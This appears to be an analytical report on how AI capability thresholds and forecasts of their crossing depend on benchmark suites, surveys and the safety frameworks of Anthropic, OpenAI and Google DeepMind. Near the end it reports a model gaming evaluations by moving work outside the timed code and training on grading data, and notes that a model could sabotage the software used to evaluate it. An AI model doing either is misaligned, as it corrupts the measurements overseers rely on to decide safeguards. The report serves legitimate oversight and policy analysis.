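In this calculation, the shorter doubling time brings Kokotajlo's date forward by about 19 months, and the lower requirement brings it forward by about 6. The waits in the table are all longer than his published forecast implies, because in the AI Futures Project's model progress accelerates as AI systems take over more of the research. The table can therefore be used to compare the two causes but not to date the crossing. Lifland's forecast also supports ranking the doubling time as the larger cause, since his date moved at least as much as Kokotajlo's with no reported change in the requirement.

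The new suite probably explains much of the change in doubling time. For models since 2024, it had shortened METR's estimate from 109 days to 89, a cut of 18%. Lifland cut his by 18% too, and Kokotajlo cut his by 27%. If they applied METR's full change to their forecasts, the suite would account for all of Lifland's cut and nearly two thirds of Kokotajlo's. These shares are upper limits, because both forecasters also relied on new models and further analysis of the existing data.

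By August, the forecasters had become less satisfied with time horizons. The AI Futures Project's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) explains that nobody knows which horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite horizon does. It gives the most weight instead to coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at AI companies. If $U$ is the uplift and $U-1$ doubles every $D$ months, the wait is

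$$D\,\log_2\!\left(\frac{U^*-1}{U_0-1}\right)$$

Kokotajlo puts today's uplift at 2, the uplift of an Automated Coder at 20 and the doubling time at 5 months, which gives a wait of 21 months. The required uplift has fairly little effect on the wait, since raising it to 32, the full model's middle estimate, adds less than 4 months.

Today's uplift is the larger source of uncertainty. Kokotajlo treats 1.04, from a METR study, as roughly a lower bound, and an April survey of Anthropic's staff gave an average of 4. With the other assumptions unchanged, the wait is 44 months if uplift is 1.04 and 13 months if it is 4. Uplift is closer to what the threshold describes than a time horizon is, but it is much harder to measure.

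Benchmarks also affect the uplift forecast. Anthropic's surveys implied that $U-1$ had doubled roughly every two months. The AI Futures Project lengthened the doubling time to about 3.5 months because Mythos Preview was above the long-term trend on Anthropic's capability index. Different benchmarks in the index would have changed this correction.

Kokotajlo found it reassuring that forecasts based on uplift, revenue and time horizons gave him almost the same date. The forecasters admit that they may have unconsciously chosen inputs to match their existing views, though they tried not to look at the results first.

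They also check their predictions against *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario they published in 2025. In April 2026, they judged that events were moving at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and in August at 70 to 90%, depending on which metrics they used and how they combined them. Between the two assessments, they dropped some older predictions about benchmarks and computing power, so the higher August figures may partly reflect the change in measures. The choice of measures matters because Kokotajlo would expect an Automated Coder in mid-2027 at 75% of the scenario's pace and in early 2028 at 60%.

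### A forecast nearly met in 18 days

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys AI experts, members of the public and "superforecasters", people with strong records of prediction. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) covers a survey that opened on April 20, 2026. The survey asked respondents to forecast the longest 80% time horizon that METR would have measured by the end of the year. The longest METR had measured so far was 1.5 hours.

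| Group | Median forecast for the end of 2026 | Doubling time this implies |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 3.4 hours | 216 days |
| Superforecasters | 3.5 hours | 209 days |
| Public | 3 hours | 255 days |

On May 8, METR added Mythos Preview with an 80% horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes. This was already above the public's forecast and only 18 minutes below the experts' forecast, with more than seven months left in the forecast period.

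The experts and superforecasters in effect predicted that the doubling time would return to the roughly seven months that Kwa and colleagues found for 2019 to early 2025. The 4.2-month doubling time that AISI calculated from METR's data would have implied a time horizon of about six hours by the end of the year. The panel may have had reasons to expect slower progress, but the first new result strongly contradicted its forecast.

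Publication delay made the forecast look worse. Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview on April 7, almost two weeks before the survey opened, so the panel was partly predicting the measured performance of a model that already existed. A forecaster predicting when a capability will exist should allow for models not yet publicly measured.

Survey respondents also forecast when a model would reach eight hours at 80% reliability. The median forecast was 2030 among experts, 2028 among superforecasters and 2037 among members of the public. Extending the 1.5-hour baseline at a 4.2-month doubling time gives February 2027.

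The panel was much less certain about artificial general intelligence, which the Forecasting Research Institute defined by performance across all mainly non-physical occupations. The forecast was for when more than half the panel would agree that such a system existed. Assuming this happens before 2100, experts gave a median of 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. This crossing date depends on the panel's judgement, so changing the benchmarks could not directly move it.

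### Whether trends can reveal a jump in advance

Trend forecasts assume that ability improves fairly smoothly. In 2022, Srivastava and colleagues reported sudden improvements on some tasks in BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, and Wei and colleagues discussed such "emergent" abilities in more detail. If dangerous abilities appeared this way, a developer might see no progress towards a threshold until a model had crossed it.

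Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that an ability that jumps suddenly on one metric can improve smoothly on another. For example, if a model passes a ten-step task only by getting every step right, its pass rate can rise sharply while its accuracy on each step improves steadily.

| Chance of getting each step right | Chance of passing the task |
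|---|---|
| 70% | 3% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% |
| 98% | 82% |

Someone who recorded only passes would have seen little progress and then a rapid rise, while scoring each step would have given much earlier warning.

A smoother metric doesn't remove every jump. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du et al., 2024) found that, even with smooth metrics, performance on some tasks stayed at the level of guessing until a model's training loss, its error in predicting text, fell below a certain value. A developer could anticipate the change by watching the loss during training, but outsiders usually can't see the loss.

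A jump can be dangerous even if the choice of metric explains it. Many attacks do damage only if every essential step works, so the all-or-nothing score may be the better proxy for the threshold. The step-by-step score is more useful for forecasting when models will reach that threshold.

The jump with Mythos Preview is harder to attribute to all-or-nothing scoring, because time horizons and capability indexes both turn many results into a continuous scale. Mythos Preview was above the trend on AISI's cyber series, Anthropic's index and Epoch AI's cyber index. The size of the jump on AISI's suite is uncertain because the suite was close to its ceiling, but the agreement among the three measures suggests a real improvement that earlier scores did not predict. Pimpale and colleagues had warned that a new way of improving models could invalidate forecasts based on older ones.

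A jump can also happen between releases. A newer version of Mythos Preview than the one AISI first tested completed the simulated attack that every other model had failed. A forecast based only on new model releases would have missed that improvement.

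## How safety frameworks decide that a threshold has been crossed

A developer with a finished model has to decide whether the model has crossed a threshold. Automated tests, trials with human participants, expert reviews and staff surveys often imply different crossing dates, so the date depends on which of them the developer trusts and on what it does when none is conclusive.

### How test results become a decision

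When Anthropic assessed Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, its biology, cybersecurity and automated-research teams tested the model and reported their findings. A separate team reviewed and criticized the report. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the company's safety policy, then made the decision.

The teams tested several snapshots, which are copies of the model saved at different points in its training. Some snapshots did better in biology and others in cybersecurity, and Anthropic used the highest score any snapshot reached. This is cautious because it can only make a crossing date earlier. Trials with human participants take longer, so Anthropic ran them on one early snapshot. If the model became more capable later in training, those trials would have missed the improvement. Anthropic checked for this by comparing the snapshot's automated scores with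 the released model's, but tests can't show much of a difference when scores are already near the maximum.

Most of Anthropic's tests are rule-out evaluations. Anthropic also uses rule-in evaluations, which have higher cut-offs because they are meant to show that a model has reached a threshold. Neither kind of result automatically determines whether a model has crossed the threshold.

A pair of tests on long, multi-step virology tasks has both kinds of cut-off. A score below 0.5 rules out a crossing of Anthropic's lower biology threshold, a score above 0.8 counts towards a crossing, and a score in between means more testing is needed. The following scores come from the system cards for Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview.

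| Model | First task | Second task |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.89 | 0.88 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.845 | 0.912 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.79 | 0.90 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 0.81 | 0.94 |

On the first task, Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 scored above the upper cut-off, Opus 4.6 scored just below it, and Mythos Preview scored just above it, but Anthropic considered Opus 4.6 its strongest biology model at the time. Luck probably explains some of this, because the scores for the first three models are the best of five attempts. If a developer dates a crossing by the first model to score above the cut-off, one lucky attempt can permanently set the date.

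### When a rule-out test saturates

A rule-out test is informative when a model fails it. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a new model can give dangerous help, and a model with that ability would pass a related test 98% of the time. How much the result changes that 10% depends on how often harmless models pass too. (All the figures are illustrative.)

| Harmless models that pass | Chance of dangerous ability after a fail | Chance after a pass |
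|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.6% | 15% |
| 90% | 2% | 11% |
| 98% | 10% | 10% |

In the first row, a fail is very reassuring and a pass is only mildly worrying. By the last row, the test has saturated, so the developer learns nothing from running it.

The developer can then treat the threshold as crossed, which dates the crossing to the first model that passed, or look for other evidence that the model is still below the threshold. The second option postpones the date until that evidence fails too, which could take a long time if the developer keeps finding more.

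A safety policy can set a default for cases where tests are inconclusive. According to Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 Protections*, the company's policy in 2025 required stronger safeguards for any model that it had not shown to be "sufficiently far below" a threshold, so a model without that evidence was treated as if it had crossed. Even so, Anthropic responded to inconclusive tests differently in two domains. For biology, it applied the safeguards in May 2025 without deciding whether Claude Opus 4 needed them, but for automated research it surveyed its staff.

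### Biology: precautions in May and July 2025

Anthropic's lower biology threshold covers models that could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use a biological weapon. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025), part of a comparison of seven AI developers, describes how Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4 against this threshold. Two groups of eight to ten contractors had up to two days to draft plans for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group could use only the internet, while the other group could also use Claude with its safeguards removed. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans.

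Techzim's *Claude Opus 4 Pushes Boundaries* (2025) reports that the plans written with Opus 4 scored 2.53 times as high as the control group's. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, told TIME that the model had performed significantly better than both Google search and earlier models.

Other evidence was more reassuring. The Stack's *Claude 4 of blackmail bioweapons and bad code* reported that expert testers found substantially more risk in some parts of the process, but also critical errors that would have stopped many people from succeeding. On automated tasks in computational biology, Opus 4 did about as well as Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released three months earlier. A developer that relied only on the automated tasks would probably have seen no reason for new safeguards.

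An uplift ratio also depends on how well the control group does. If the maximum score was 100%, the control group in this trial must have averaged below 40%, since 2.53 times a higher score would exceed the maximum. If the control group had averaged 60%, the ratio could not have exceeded 1.67. Better-qualified participants or a more useful internet could therefore lower the ratio and delay a crossing. Anthropic defines uplift relative to the tools available in 2023, so a control group that uses newer tools makes the uplift look smaller.

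Ho and Berg's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* reports that Anthropic concluded that clearly ruling out the threshold was "not possible". Anthropic called the new safeguards precautionary and provisional. More than ten months later, when it assessed Mythos Preview, it had still not settled the question. By then it had renamed the threshold, and it wrote that it was hard to be confident whether a model passes it. The company's 2026 policy allows a less detailed analysis when the necessary safeguards are already in place. There may never be a confirmed crossing date, because Anthropic now has little reason to run the tests that would establish one.

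OpenAI took a similar precaution with ChatGPT agent in July 2025. The Future of Life Institute's comparison from that month lists a human uplift trial for Anthropic but not for OpenAI, Google DeepMind or the four other developers it covers. The two precautions came less than two months apart but were based on different evidence, so their dates can't show which company's model first provided a given amount of help.

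A shared test makes comparison easier, but two developers who use the same test could still get dates months apart if they set different cut-offs. Developers share a virology test with images through the Frontier Model Forum. Human experts averaged 22.1% on it, and Anthropic uses that average as its cut-off. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 39.7%, Opus 4.5 scored 47.7%, Opus 4.6 scored 48.3% and Mythos Preview scored 57.4%. All four are far above the cut-off, so the test can no longer help to rule out that a model has crossed the threshold. If the cut-off were twice the experts' average, Opus 4.5 would be the first of these models to exceed it, in November 2025. If it were 50%, the first would be Mythos Preview, in April 2026.

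### The cut-off for the higher biology threshold

Anthropic has changed both the wording of its higher biology threshold and how it measures whether a model has crossed it. When Anthropic assessed Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, a model had to be able to raise a second-tier state weapons programme to the level of a first-tier one. By April 2026, it had to be able to significantly help actors such as moderately resourced teams with expert backing cause far more damage than COVID-19 did.

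Anthropic acknowledges that, on a very literal reading of the new wording, Mythos Preview and many other models already provide significant help, because they make such teams more productive. But it interprets the threshold as a much larger change, like having constant access to a world-leading expert, and expects to revise the text to match that intention. The threshold was therefore crossed before Mythos Preview on the literal reading, but had not yet been crossed on Anthropic's.

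Up to Opus 4.6, Anthropic measured progress towards this threshold partly with a trial in which people with biology PhDs write a full laboratory protocol for a difficult virus. Graders look for 18 critical failures, any one of which would make the protocol useless. Anthropic originally regarded an average below 4.5 failures as an important signal. In February 2026, after consulting experts, it lowered the cut-off to 1.8. In April, the system card for Mythos Preview kept that cut-off but listed the trial under known biological weapons, which belong to the lower threshold.

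| Model used | Days allowed | Average critical failures | Below 4.5? | Below 1.8? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 2 | 8.4 | No | No |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 | 5.6 | No | No |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3 | 6.6 | No | No |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 3 | 4.3 | Yes | No |

Under the old cut-off, Mythos Preview would have been the first model to give the signal, on April 7, 2026, and under the trial's old classification that signal would have counted towards the higher threshold. If the average keeps falling by the same number of failures a month as it did from Opus 4 to Mythos Preview, it will reach the new cut-off of 1.8 around October 2026. If it keeps falling by the same percentage a month, it will get there around May 2027. The new cut-off therefore delays the signal by roughly 6 to 14 months, although four noisy results are a weak basis for a trend.

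Anthropic announced the change before it published Mythos Preview's result, and Opus 4.6 would have missed either cut-off, so the change did not reverse a published crossing. Anthropic's reason also seems plausible. Someone who follows a written protocol in a laboratory will run into further problems, so even a few critical failures on paper matter.

The trial is too small to date a crossing precisely. Twelve people used Mythos Preview, and three more failures among them would have kept the average from falling below 4.5. The time allowed also varied, which may help explain why people using Opus 4.5 did better than those using Opus 4.6.

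More than a dozen experts rated Mythos Preview's help on a scale of 0 to 4. Anthropic treats a median of at least 2 as a sign that a model has reached the lower threshold. For the higher one, at least a third of the experts, and no fewer than three, must give a 4. The median was 2, two biology experts gave a 3 and nobody gave a 4. Mythos Preview would have fallen short of the higher threshold even if Anthropic had required only 3s from a third of the experts. In a trial that Anthropic does use for the higher threshold, ten biologists with PhDs planned a catastrophic biological scenario with the model's help. The graders found no plan that was both greatly improved by the model and likely to succeed. These two results are better evidence than the protocol trial that the model was below the higher threshold, because a small change in the protocol trial's cut-off reverses its result.

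### Cybersecurity: one ability, three triggers

OpenAI first treated a model as High in cybersecurity on February 5, 2026, when it released GPT-5.3-Codex and applied the classification as a precaution. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 the same day. Anthropic reported that the model had saturated all of the company's cyber tests and showed abilities the company had expected only later, but it had no formal cyber threshold for the model to cross.

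Six months later, OpenAI could no longer rule out that Astra had reached Critical. Under the definition that Anterola and colleagues reproduce, a model reaches that level if, without human help, it can find previously unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems and build working attacks of every severity. It also reaches Critical if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target, given only a general goal.

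The "or" in this definition helps explain why OpenAI's warning came before its declaration. OpenAI could rule out Critical only if it was confident that Astra met neither condition, so doubt about one was enough to stop it from doing so. To declare a crossing, it needed evidence that Astra met at least one. The first condition is slow to confirm because a single successful attack isn't enough. The definition doesn't specify how many systems count as "many".

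OpenAI gave its warning on August 7 after a few days of tests, and needed further testing before it declared on September 1 that the Critical threshold had been crossed. The precautionary decision in February came 183 days before the warning and 208 days before the declaration.

#### Claude Mythos Preview by OpenAI's definitions

Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview, with little human guidance, found previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers and often turned them into working attacks. This seems to meet OpenAI's definition of High, which covers automating the discovery and exploitation of useful software flaws. If so, the model crossed that threshold no later than April 7, 2026.

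Opus 4.6 turned known Firefox flaws into working attacks only twice in several hundred attempts, which is weak evidence that it could automate this work. But a developer that applied High as a precaution might have applied it to Opus 4.6 because its tests were saturated. The crossing date would then be February 5, 61 days earlier.

It is less clear whether Mythos Preview reached Critical. It was the first model to complete a simulated attack on a corporate network that would take an expert more than ten hours. However, the simulated network had no active defences, and the model failed in another simulation that involved industrial equipment. It also found no new way out of a properly configured and updated sandbox, an isolated environment that restricts what software can do. These failures count against a crossing but may not rule one out, because the testers limited the model's tokens and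 its performance was still improving when it reached the limit. A cautious reviewer could have concluded "cannot rule out" in April, four months before OpenAI did so for Astra.

Anthropic restricted access to Mythos Preview largely because of these cybersecurity abilities, although its policy did not require it to. An earlier version of the policy had mentioned automated destructive cyberattacks but left both the threshold and the safeguards undecided. Anterola and colleagues point out that version 3.0 dropped the category without resolving either. A developer can act without a formal threshold, but Anthropic has no official crossing date for cybersecurity, and the policy does not require it to restrict the next model in the same way.

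#### Google DeepMind's harm-based threshold

A model crosses Google DeepMind's threshold if it helps with serious cyberattacks enough to cause additional expected harm "at severe scale", compared with a world without generative AI. Anterola and colleagues conclude that a model could reach OpenAI's High threshold without crossing Google DeepMind's.

They calculate the expected annual harm from one type of attack as

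$$E[H] = N \times P \times h$$

where $N$ is the number of attempts, $P$ is the chance that an attempt succeeds and $h$ is the average harm from a success. Suppose criminals make 1,000 attempts a year, succeed 2% of the time and do $1 million of damage with each success. The expected harm is $20 million. If a publicly available model doubles the number of attempts and raises the success rate to 3%, the expected harm is $60 million, so the model adds $40 million.

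The added harm depends on who can use the model. Anterola and colleagues multiply it by a factor that is 1 for public access through a company's servers, lower for restricted access, and potentially higher when anyone can download the model. If restricted access reduced the factor to 0.1, the added harm in this example would fall from $40 million to $4 million. A model that started with restricted access would then cross a $10 million threshold on the day of its public release. But under OpenAI's definitions, it could cross the threshold while only a few partners had access, or before anyone outside the company did.

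The estimate of existing harm can matter too, if "severe" means a large increase over it. Anterola and colleagues cite an estimate of about $500 billion a year for global cybercrime, with a 90% interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. Losses reported to the FBI in 2024 came to only $16.6 billion, which they treat as a lower bound. A threshold of 1% added harm would be $5 billion with the global estimate and $166 million with the FBI figure. If the harm added by AI doubled every six months, it would pass the lower threshold almost two and a half years before the higher one. (The 1% and the six months are illustrative.)

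A harm-based threshold is closer to what regulators care about, but a developer can't measure harm directly before release. The developer has to predict how criminals will behave, and two reasonable predictions could give crossing dates that are years apart. A test of ability can produce a result within days, but it may lead to safeguards on a model that would do little harm in practice.

### Automated research: from tests to judgement

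In 2025, Anthropic's main threshold for automated research was the ability to do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher. In a pilot report on sabotage risk, Anthropic (2025) judged that Claude Opus 4 had not crossed it. For later models, the company used staff surveys and tasks such as speeding up machine-learning code. The table shows two of the automated results. On the first, a score above 0.6 means the company can no longer use the test to rule out that a model has crossed the threshold. On the second, a 300-fold speed-up represents about 40 hours of expert work.

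| Model | Small research projects | Best speed-up of code | Staff who thought that it could replace an entry-level researcher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.604 | 252 times | 0 of 18 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.612 | 190 times, or 427 with an experimental scaffold | 5 of 16 at first, 0 after follow-up |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 0.65 | 399 times | 5 of 18, with no follow-up |

Anthropic wrote that Opus 4.5 had only just reached its rule-out limits. If Anthropic had treated those limits as it treated the biology threshold for Opus 4, the crossing date would have been November 24, 2025. Instead, it relied on the staff survey and its experience with long tasks, and concluded that Opus 4.5 was below the threshold. Eight months later, when it released Claude Opus 5 in July 2026, it still reported no crossing of its 2026 version of the threshold.

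Anthropic did not treat passing a test as crossing the threshold, because in November 2025 it expected models to soon solve every short, well-defined task that human experts can, while still struggling to work with colleagues over several weeks. A test of short tasks would then saturate well before a model could replace a researcher.

The choice of scaffold also changes when models pass tests. With Anthropic's experimental scaffold, Opus 4.6 passed the 40-hour line for speeding up code in February 2026. With the standard scaffold, no model passed it until Mythos Preview did 61 days later.

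Opus 4.6 even failed an easier test. Anthropic had set a checkpoint for software tasks of two to eight hours, which a model could reach by solving more than half of 45 SWE-bench Verified problems that would each take a person more than an hour. Opus 4.6 solved 47% of them. METR's standard analysis, based on a different task suite, gave the same model a 50% time horizon of almost 12 hours, which would put it past the checkpoint. No safeguard depended on the result, because Anthropic had already met the checkpoint's requirements.

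#### What the staff surveys can show

The surveys replaced one measurement problem with another, because respondents could misunderstand the threshold or change their minds. For Opus 4.6, Anthropic asked whether better scaffolds and tools could turn the model into a replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months. Three of the 16 respondents thought this likely, and two thought it already possible. Several of these five had given other answers that seemed inconsistent with this, so Anthropic contacted all five. They either had misunderstood the threshold or became more pessimistic on reflection, and Anthropic recorded the result as 0 of 16.

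The follow-up may have corrected real mistakes, but because Anthropic contacted only people who had said yes, it could only lower the count. For Mythos Preview, one respondent thought the model was already a replacement, and four gave it a 50% chance of becoming one within three months. Anthropic suspected that conversations with these respondents would lower the numbers too, but did not follow up. The initial results hardly changed between the two models, at 31% and 28%, but comparing the published 0 of 16 with 5 of 18 would suggest a large jump.

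The samples are also small. If 17% of Anthropic's technical staff thought that a model could replace an entry-level researcher, a random sample of 16 would contain none of them about 5% of the time. Neither group was chosen at random, and the two differed. For Opus 4.5, Anthropic surveyed some of its heaviest users of Claude, who may work on tasks that are unusually easy to automate. For Opus 4.6, it deliberately included a wider range of staff, some of whom may have known the model less well.

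#### Safeguards without a declared crossing

Anthropic met the threshold's requirements without deciding whether a model had crossed it. If a model had crossed it, Anthropic would have needed strong security, which it already had, and an argument that it was managing the risk from a model with harmful goals of its own. In November 2025, it promised to write such an argument for every frontier model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5. Anthropic never declared a crossing, but it published this main safeguard for Opus 4.6 on February 10, 2026, five days after the model's release.

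Later that month, Anthropic replaced the threshold with two new ones. The first covers models that have access to sensitive systems and some ability to act covertly. Anthropic applied it to Mythos Preview and believes it would also cover several earlier models, so the rewritten policy moved that crossing date into the past. The second covers automated research and refers to a doubled pace of progress. Anthropic judged that Mythos Preview had not crossed it, which moved that crossing date into the future.

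Anthropic no longer counts its automated tasks as evidence about the research threshold, because recent models pass nearly all of them. Its decision that Mythos Preview had not crossed the threshold therefore rested mainly on the Responsible Scaling Officer's judgement. The trend in Anthropic's capability index had bent upwards, which was evidence against that decision, and Anthropic had to argue that human research had caused the bend.

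### What outsiders can check

Anterola and colleagues object that developers often rely on private tests, so third parties can't easily verify whether a model has crossed a threshold. They also worry that a company could use a weaker trigger, release its model sooner and still claim to meet similar commitments, which would pressure its rivals to follow. Judgement is even harder to check than a private test, which an auditor can at least repeat.

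Anthropic concedes much of this. It calls the basis of its decision on Mythos Preview "inherently difficult" to make legible, because the model does very well on any task that is clear and checkable enough for a formal test. The model still falls short of a researcher mostly on work that nobody has found a good way to score. If that is right, publishing more scores wouldn't help much. It would also mean that the company lost its checkable evidence at about the time a crossing became plausible.

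To give outsiders some idea of the remaining gap, Anthropic published three examples of Mythos Preview's failures. In one, a user found four factual errors in a tutorial the model had written. In another, the model gave two confident and contradictory explanations of a technical rule that a single test could have settled. In the third, it ran about 160 further experiments, most of them repeats of identical code, in search of a lucky measurement. Anthropic reports that several staff had worked on weaknesses like these for months. It chose the examples to illustrate its conclusion, so they don't show how often the model fails in these ways, or how often human researchers do.

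In an outside test, an early version of Mythos Preview found four of the five main insights needed to solve an unpublished machine-learning problem, while Opus 4.6 found two. The testers estimated that an experienced engineer would need between several days and a week to reach those four. Mythos Preview missed the fifth because it had limited time and judged its own ideas poorly. Anthropic cautions that the task gave quick and clear feedback, which makes it easier to automate than most research. The test shows a large improvement, but one problem isn't enough to determine when a model could replace a research team.

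Automated scores also need human checking. In one test, Mythos Preview moved the work outside the part of the program that Anthropic was timing. In another, it trained its solution on the data reserved for grading. Anthropic excluded runs with such problems and had people review the best runs. If Anthropic had missed these problems, the model could have passed a cut-off by cheating.

Under time pressure, Anthropic used Opus 4.6 to fix the software used to evaluate it. Anthropic found no sign of sabotage and considered the risk small, but acknowledges that a model with harmful goals could influence the measurements used to decide whether it needs safeguards.

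### Declared dates and alternative dates

The last column gives the date under another developer's definition if there is enough evidence to determine it. Otherwise, it gives the date under a different rule from the same developer. The entries for Mythos Preview under OpenAI's definitions are based on an interpretation of published results, and OpenAI's reviewers might disagree with them.

| Domain | Developer | Evidence relied on | Date declared | Date under another rule |
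|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology, lower threshold | Anthropic | Uplift trial and expert testing could not rule it out | May 2025, as a precaution | Unknown under OpenAI's rules |
| Biology | OpenAI | Precaution, with no human uplift trial listed | July 2025, as a precaution | Unknown on Anthropic's trial |
| Biology, higher threshold | Anthropic | Expert ratings and a trial of catastrophic scenarios | Not crossed by Mythos Preview | Signal on April 7, 2026, if the protocol trial had kept its old classification and cut-off |
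| Cybersecurity, High | OpenAI | Precaution | February 5, 2026 | None at Anthropic; possibly later at Google DeepMind |
| Cybersecurity, Critical | OpenAI | Tests and expert assessments | September 1, 2026, after a warning on August 7 | No equivalent level at Anthropic or Google DeepMind |
| Cybersecurity | Anthropic | Tests and real software, but no threshold | None | OpenAI's High: April 7, 2026, or February 5 as a precaution |
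| Automated research | Anthropic | Daily use, surveys and judgement | Not crossed by July 2026 | November 24, 2025, if saturated tests had counted as a crossing; not crossed by Mythos Preview at OpenAI's fivefold pace |

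## Designing thresholds that survive a change of suite

A crossing date always depends on the tests used, but a developer can choose rules that make a change of tests matter less. The simplest rule is to act before the system reaches the threshold. The distance below the threshold at which the developer acts is called the safety margin, and it allows for measurement error and delay.

### How wide a margin has to be

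Suppose a test finds a developer's best model just short of the score that triggers action. The developer doesn't test again for several months, and then needs more months to install safeguards. Ability keeps rising throughout, and the original score may have been too low. The margin $M$ has to cover all of this:

$$M = r\,(T_{\text{test}} + T_{\text{install}}) + z\sigma$$

Here $r$ is the pace of progress, $T_{\text{test}}$ is the time between evaluations and $T_{\text{install}}$ is the time needed to install safeguards. The last term allows for measurement error with standard deviation $\sigma$. Setting $z$ to 1.645 leaves a 5% chance that the score is too low by more than the allowance.

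The inputs below are illustrative, with a pace of 14 points a year and a standard deviation of 2 points.

| Time between tests | Time to install safeguards | Margin | Equivalent progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 6 months | 13.8 points | 360 days |
| 3 months | 1 month | 8.0 points | 207 days |
| 3 months | None, because development stops | 6.8 points | 177 days |
| 12 months | 6 months | 24.3 points | 633 days |

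The one-month installation time comes from *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025), in which a hypothetical developer has a month to improve its safeguards or restrict access after an evaluation predicts too much risk. The paper calls that figure arbitrary. If the developer instead stops making its models more capable until the safeguards are ready, it can halve the first margin in the table.

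More frequent testing helps only if the tests stay accurate. Monthly tests with twice the error would need a margin of 14.7 points, slightly more than quarterly tests with the original error would. Cheap tests can still help developers decide when to run expensive ones. METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, a template for developers behind the frontier, starts with low-cost evaluations and includes "pre-hazard" thresholds as well as thresholds for hazardous capabilities.

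The table's 3.3-point allowance for error equals 86 days of progress. METR's January 2026 revision moved the crossing dates it affected by 102 days on average, so the allowance should cover the choice of suite as well as noise within one suite. If the choice of suite adds an independent error that is also 3.3 points, the first margin grows by only 35 days of progress, to 15.2 points, because independent errors partly cancel.

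For time horizons, the margin is a ratio. At a doubling time of 129 days, horizons grow 4.4-fold in nine months. Allowing another factor of 2 for the choice of tasks, a developer with an eight-hour threshold should start work on safeguards when a model's horizon reaches about 55 minutes. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed that mark in February 2025 on both the old and new METR suites, 346 days before Claude Opus 4.6 passed eight hours. The margin was narrow, but if it had fallen short, o3 would have triggered the work 51 days later. Either way, safeguards that took six months would have been finished before Opus 4.6 arrived.

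The suite also has to work at the lower trigger. Gekker and colleagues recommend testing both at the dangerous level and within some margin of it. If models at the threshold score 50% on a benchmark with a slope of 0.2, models 14 points below it would score only about 6%. That is too close to the floor to measure accurately, so the developer needs easier tasks as well.

A margin measured in points covers less time when progress speeds up. If progress doubled from 14 to 28 points a year, a 10.5-point margin meant to cover nine months would cover only four and a half. A sudden jump can also use up part of the margin. Claude Mythos Preview scored 5.8 points above the earlier trend on Anthropic's index, and allowing for a jump of that size would mean widening the margin by about five months of progress at the 14-point rate.

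Wide margins put costly safeguards in place early, but by less than the full margin. Gekker and colleagues warn that an evaluation that is too strict can restrict useful models for no benefit, and that people may then distrust it when a real danger appears. With a one-year margin, a smooth trend and quarterly tests, the developer notices the trigger a month and a half late on average and then spends six months installing safeguards, so they are in place about four and a half months before they are needed. If the threshold itself is too low, the safeguards arrive even earlier than necessary, because the margin adds to that error.

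### Early-warning levels in practice

The first version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, published in May 2024, included a margin. The company aimed to test its models after every sixfold increase in effective compute, which combines computing power, data, model size and better algorithms, and after every three months of fine-tuning. If effective compute grows ninefold in a year, as in Anthropic's example of normal progress, a sixfold increase takes about ten months.

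Google DeepMind planned early-warning evaluations that a model would pass more than one testing interval before it reached a "Critical Capability Level", the company's term for a capability threshold. This margin covered the time between tests but not the time needed to install safeguards. If safeguards weren't ready, the company would pause deployment or development, or take other steps such as running more precise tests, to keep models from reaching the level without them.

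The current version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) has no fixed testing interval. The company assesses a new frontier model before its first external deployment. It repeats the assessment for a later version only if that version has gained enough ability to undermine the argument that the risk is acceptable. To detect such gains, it checks models after further training, partly with general benchmarks. If those benchmarks are saturated, the checks could miss a real gain, and the company might not run the more detailed tests.

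Google DeepMind now uses "alert thresholds" for early warning. It sets them "marginally earlier" than its critical levels and can adjust them, or test more often, if progress makes the margin too small. This flexibility is useful, but the framework doesn't specify the size of the margin. With the illustrative inputs above, a safe margin would be about a year of progress, which is more than "marginally" suggests.

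*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) criticized similar wording in an earlier version and gave the company 10% for evaluation frequency. It objected that the company neither defined its margin nor explained what determined how often it tested. It also argued that testing shouldn't depend on noticing a jump in ability, because the jump may already be too large to prepare for. Testing at fixed intervals would address this last objection, though some of the tests would be unnecessary.

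Google DeepMind can also move an alert threshold after a model reaches it, if the company judges that the risk is still acceptable and the model is still far from the critical level. Moving the threshold corrects an alert that was too sensitive, but a developer could do this repeatedly to postpone action. According to ConductAtlas' *Cyber Alert Threshold Disclosure*, Gemini 3.1 Pro has reached the cybersecurity alert threshold. Without a published margin, outsiders can't tell how much warning the alert gives.

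In April 2026, Google DeepMind added Tracked Capability Levels, which cover "significant but not severe" harm. The review *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, by a member of the research organization GovAI, supports the extra layer but points out that the framework doesn't explain how significant harm differs from severe harm. Apart from severity, the tracked and critical levels for biological weapons cover nearly the same ability, so two reviewers could assign the same test results to different levels.

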